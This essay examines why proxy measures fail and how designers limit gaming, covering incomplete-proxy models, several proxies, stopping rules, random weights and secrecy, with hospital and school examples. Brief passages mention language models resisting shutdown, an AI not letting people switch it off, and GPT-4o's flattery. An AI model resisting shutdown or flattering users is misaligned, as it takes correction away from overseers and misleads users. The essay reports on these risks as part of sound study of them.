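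The algorithm also cannot group images by a detail that the classifier's internal calculations discard, because the lists of numbers won't contain it. More importantly, somebody has to define an error before the search begins. An algorithm that searches hospital records for groups with high death rates may identify patients admitted at weekends, but it won't reveal that dignity matters. Slice discovery mostly undoes aggregation by showing where a known attribute is poor. It leads to a new attribute only if a person looks at a failing group and notices one.

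### Reading cases and complaints

Reviewers can also read case files and complaints without a fixed list of categories. They write a short note on each, group similar notes into themes, and compare the themes with the attributes the ministry already measures. It helps to ask why each complaint matters, as Shi and Knox do with the items on a list of objectives. A cancelled operation might matter because the patient's illness got worse, because a relative lost a day's pay, or because nobody apologised.

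The Good–Turing formula, which biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, can help reviewers decide when to stop reading complaints. The chance that the next complaint raises a new theme is roughly the number of themes that have appeared exactly once divided by the number of complaints read. If reviewers have sorted 200 complaints by main theme and 6 themes have appeared exactly once, the chance is about 3%.

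This estimate applies only to people who complain. Patients who died can't write in, others may fear worse treatment if they do, and some don't know that anything went wrong. People also seldom complain about a fault they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Complaints are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. Suppose rudeness affects 5% of patients and a tenth of them complain, while a billing error affects 1% and half of them complain. The two problems produce the same number of complaints, though rudeness is five times as common. After reviewers find a theme in the complaints, they still need a random sample of patients to estimate how many people it affects.

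### Keeping unmeasured attributes constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed ways to pursue an incomplete proxy without the losses that their model predicts when attributes compete for a fixed budget. In one, the designers forbid the machine from changing any unmeasured attribute and give it, as its proxy, the true value function with those attributes fixed at their starting levels. The proxy then equals the true value in every state the machine can reach, so raising the proxy also raises the true value.

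In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone from a starting point of (2, 2) raises the value from 4 to about 4.25. If beauty has to stay at 2, happiness can rise only to 4, but the value rises to 6. From (3, 3), maximising happiness alone lowers the value by 1.75, but raises it by 0.58 if beauty has to stay at 3.

The guarantee is only that things do not get worse. The best possible value is about 6.64, which neither starting point reaches, and an attribute that starts at its minimum stays there. The larger difficulty is that the machine must avoid affecting things nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early research tries to do this by limiting changes to the whole state of the world, and they expect it to remain hard to do reliably. A hospital could not prove that it had kept dignity constant unless someone measured it.

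### Changing what the proxy tracks

The other proposal is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the designers find the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the most extra value per unit of extra cost, and put as many of them as they can into the proxy.

With the efficient optimiser described earlier, this improves the true value at every step, as long as the designers intervene before the optimiser has moved far. If the proxy can include *J* attributes, the guarantee lasts until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

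The guarantee can end before the best state is reached. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). If the proxy can include only two attributes, the guarantee ends at levels such as (4, 4, 4, 7.2), because the three lowest attributes are tied for the highest sensitivity. The value there is 19.2, while the best possible is 20.

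Combining both proposals removes this shortfall. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine keeps the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state, assuming compactness, concave value and convex cost. If the website starts with low revenue and engagement, two rounds are enough.

| Round | In the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
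|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

But round 2 requires the designers to include community well-being, which they had left out because it was extremely difficult to measure. Neth's main objection is that any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the designers must be able to measure all of them, and if they could, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. They also need to know the true value to calculate sensitivity. In the combined version, they have to hold constant attributes that they may be unable to measure. His earlier objection to compactness applies here too.

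The objection defeats the proposal as a complete procedure, but part of the proposal may still be usable. Choosing which attributes to track requires only a ranking of their sensitivities. Patients' groups might be confident that hospitals neglect dignity much more than survival, even if nobody can put a number on either. A ministry could then pay to measure dignity, despite the difficulty, for a year or two instead of measuring everything all the time. It would have no guarantee of reaching the best state, or even of improving, if the groups were wrong. Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes avoid proxy failure.

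### Using several proxies

People can require good results on several proxies at once instead of replacing one proxy with another. Neth mentions this as an existing technique in machine learning, but objects that a set of proxies can still miss attributes that nobody can measure.

Using several proxies helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five language models wrongly approves 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all five approve only one bad answer in 100,000. If all five learned from people who like flattery, they may approve the same flattering answers, in which case requiring them to agree helps little.

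Shi and Knox recommend a varied set of proxies, so that nobody can game them all without doing something close to what the designer wants. This aim is useful but hard to check. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a school system that adds tests in more subjects. The extra tests do nothing about pupils who cheat, and they may take up more teaching time.

### Stopping when things get worse

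Neth himself suggests "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they can construct, stop if the true value starts to fall, and then try to construct a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are improving or getting worse, not by how much. The method does not guarantee an improvement, because the true value might fall immediately, but it limits the damage.

The main difficulty is noticing soon enough that the true value is falling. In the example of happiness and beauty, the true value starts at 6 and goes to 6.58, 6, 5.17 and 4.25 over four steps. Someone who sees each result immediately will stop when the value has dropped back to 6, no better or worse than at the start. If they see results one step late, they will still be looking at 6.58 at that point and will not stop until the value is 5.17. Unless they can undo the last steps, they will end up worse off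 than when they started.

A fall may also have a cause other than the score. If patients' health gets worse during an epidemic, a ministry might abandon a score that was helping. A good harvest or a new drug could likewise hide the harm a score does. Neth leaves this problem open. A ministry could partly solve it by introducing the score at randomly chosen hospitals first and comparing them with the rest, as researchers did with teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh. The comparison removes most outside causes, but it still requires a measure of whether patients are better off.

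Someone must also be able to stop optimizing a failing proxy. Neth notes that laws or institutions may keep the proxy in place, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off. There is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although he thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Uncertain weights

Organisations can also make a score harder to exploit by hiding how they will calculate it. *U.S. News* published the weights it used to rank law schools. Some schools cut their full-time places to raise their students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses this and other examples to motivate a mathematical model of when uncertainty about the weights helps.

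An employer pays a worker for two tasks and needs both. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, but only the workers know which type they are. The harder task takes λ times as much effort per unit as the easier one, and extra work on either makes both more burdensome.

With known weights and pay that rises in proportion to each measure, the employer cannot get both types of worker to do both tasks. A worker will do both only if the harder task pays λ times as much as the easier one. But the workers who find that task easy will want the same contract and then do only that task, so offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem.

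The employer can instead announce a random draw. One task will earn a rate of β and the other only *k*β, where *k* is between −1 and 1, and workers find out which is which after they have finished. If they dislike risk, they will do some of each task, in the same way that a student who doesn't know the exam questions revises the whole syllabus. When a worker does both tasks, the difference in effort between them is

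gap = ln((λ − *k*) / (1 − *k*λ)) / (*r*β(1 − *k*)),

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk. The table uses invented values, λ = 1.2, β = 1 and *k* = 0, so the draw selects one task to reward and ignores the other.

| Dislike of risk (*r*) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Ederer and colleagues proved that some contract with known weights is better than the draw if any of the following is true:

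- the employer already knows which task each worker finds easier;
- workers find both tasks equally easy, unless the errors in the two measures are identical;
- workers don't dislike risk enough to do both tasks;
- the employer's need for balance is no stronger than the workers' preference for the easier task.

Avoiding all four is necessary but not sufficient. They proved that a well-designed draw wins when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the measures contain little error. It also wins when the errors are very small or almost the same in both measures. In each case, the employer must also care enough about balance. It then does nearly as well as if it knew every worker's type.

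The disadvantage is the risk that workers bear. The draw itself is random, and the bonus may depend on a single inaccurate measure instead of an average of two. If the measurement errors are independent and equally large, using one measure doubles the variance that they add to a worker's pay. The employer has to pay workers more to accept this risk.

The model also assumes that the employer can measure both tasks. An attribute that nobody measures has zero weight in every draw. Random weights can therefore discourage hospitals from neglecting infection control to focus on survival, but they give hospitals no reason to care about an unmeasured attribute such as dignity.

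### Secrecy and other ways to limit gaming

Manheim discusses a wider range of methods and the drawbacks of each.

| Method | How it limits gaming | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure secret | People cannot aim at a measure they don't know | They may guess it, and the rewards gradually reveal it |
| Choose some weights afterwards | Evaluators can drop a measure that people have gamed | It may be unfair or corrupt, and feedback comes late |
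| Randomise measures or weights | Gaming any one measure pays less on average | Rewards match the goal less closely and can seem arbitrary |
| Use several different measures | Gaming becomes harder, and fewer attributes count for nothing | Each measure needs its own protection |

Keeping measures secret can protect even an attribute that nobody measures. If hospital staff know that the ministry wants good care but don't know what it checks, they have a reason to treat patients with dignity in case the ministry checks that. This works only if they understand the objective, because otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary. The protection also disappears once staff learn that the ministry doesn't check dignity, so Manheim thinks secrecy works best for a measure that people use once and then replace, like an exam paper.

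Some of the methods work better together. If evaluators choose the weights afterwards, hospitals may suspect them of favouring their friends. Committing in advance to draw the weights at random at the end of the year removes that suspicion. A ministry could also assign different measures to randomly chosen groups of hospitals and learn which measures lead to better care, but it would need a fuller assessment to judge the results.

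Manheim recommends holding a "pre-mortem" before introducing a measure, in which people imagine that the measure has failed and work out how others gamed it. He warns against responding with a rule for every trick they think of. For example, paying teachers for classroom hours may discourage them from preparing lessons, but also prescribing preparation hours would take away their freedom to decide what their pupils need. Manheim supports his advice with examples and earlier research but does not test the methods against each other.

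### What measuring more achieves

Adding an attribute to a proxy can greatly increase the true value even if others are still missing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, suppose the designers give equal weight to *J* of the four attributes and the rest fall to zero. Each measured attribute then reaches 10/√*J*, so the true value is 10√*J*.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final true value | Change from a start of 16 |
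|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | +1.3 |
| 4 | 20 | +4 |

Measuring a third attribute turns a loss into a gain, even though the fourth still falls to zero. The gain depends on one attribute being able to make up for another. If the true value were the product of the four levels, a site with no community well-being would be worthless however good the rest was, and measuring three attributes would be no better than measuring one.

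Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected attribute can be worthwhile. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Counting the hours spent on art would at least discourage schools from abolishing it. But measuring more can take too much time. Tests use up lesson time, and staff who must regularly rate each other's work have less time to do their own.

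New measures can also become targets unintentionally. English schools introduced a phonics check to identify young children at risk of reading difficulties. According to Manheim, it was useful for that purpose but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. He gives a similar example from American health insurance. If an insurer pays for the treatment of panic disorder but not of generalised anxiety disorder, a doctor may change the diagnosis so that the patient can afford care. The records then become less accurate for anyone using them to study illness.

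A commenter on an online forum conjectured that blocking simple errors makes the remaining error smaller but spreads it over more dimensions, making it subtler and harder to model. The commenter expects this to happen as developers keep correcting language models, but offered no data. Developers could test the idea by recording the faults reviewers find after each correction and checking whether the faults become more varied and take longer to detect.

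Finally, somebody usually has to combine the measures again, and the combined result can mislead. Manheim cites a comparison of American states in which some with diverse populations ranked lower for education overall but did better for every group of pupils. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the kidney-stone study. Publishing each group's results separately avoids the mistake but makes it harder to rank or reward states.

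Shi and Knox propose finding the weights by asking people to choose between imaginary cases. Suppose survival has weight *w* and infection control has weight 1 − *w*. A patient who prefers a hospital rated 10 for survival and 2 for infection control to one rated 6 for both must have a *w* above ½. A second choice, between a hospital rated 7 for survival and 3 for infection control and the one rated 6 for both, shows whether *w* is above ¾. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven questions narrow it to less than 0.01. With more attributes, the number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of attributes.

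Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so the answers never conflict, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But conflicting answers can be a useful warning that no set of weights fits the patient. A patient might refuse any hospital rated below 3 for infection control, which no set of weights can represent, and the method would still produce weights. The ministry could guard against this by asking a few extra questions at the end and checking whether the weights predict the answers. If they don't, it should ask the patient why, since the reason may be an attribute that isn't on the list.
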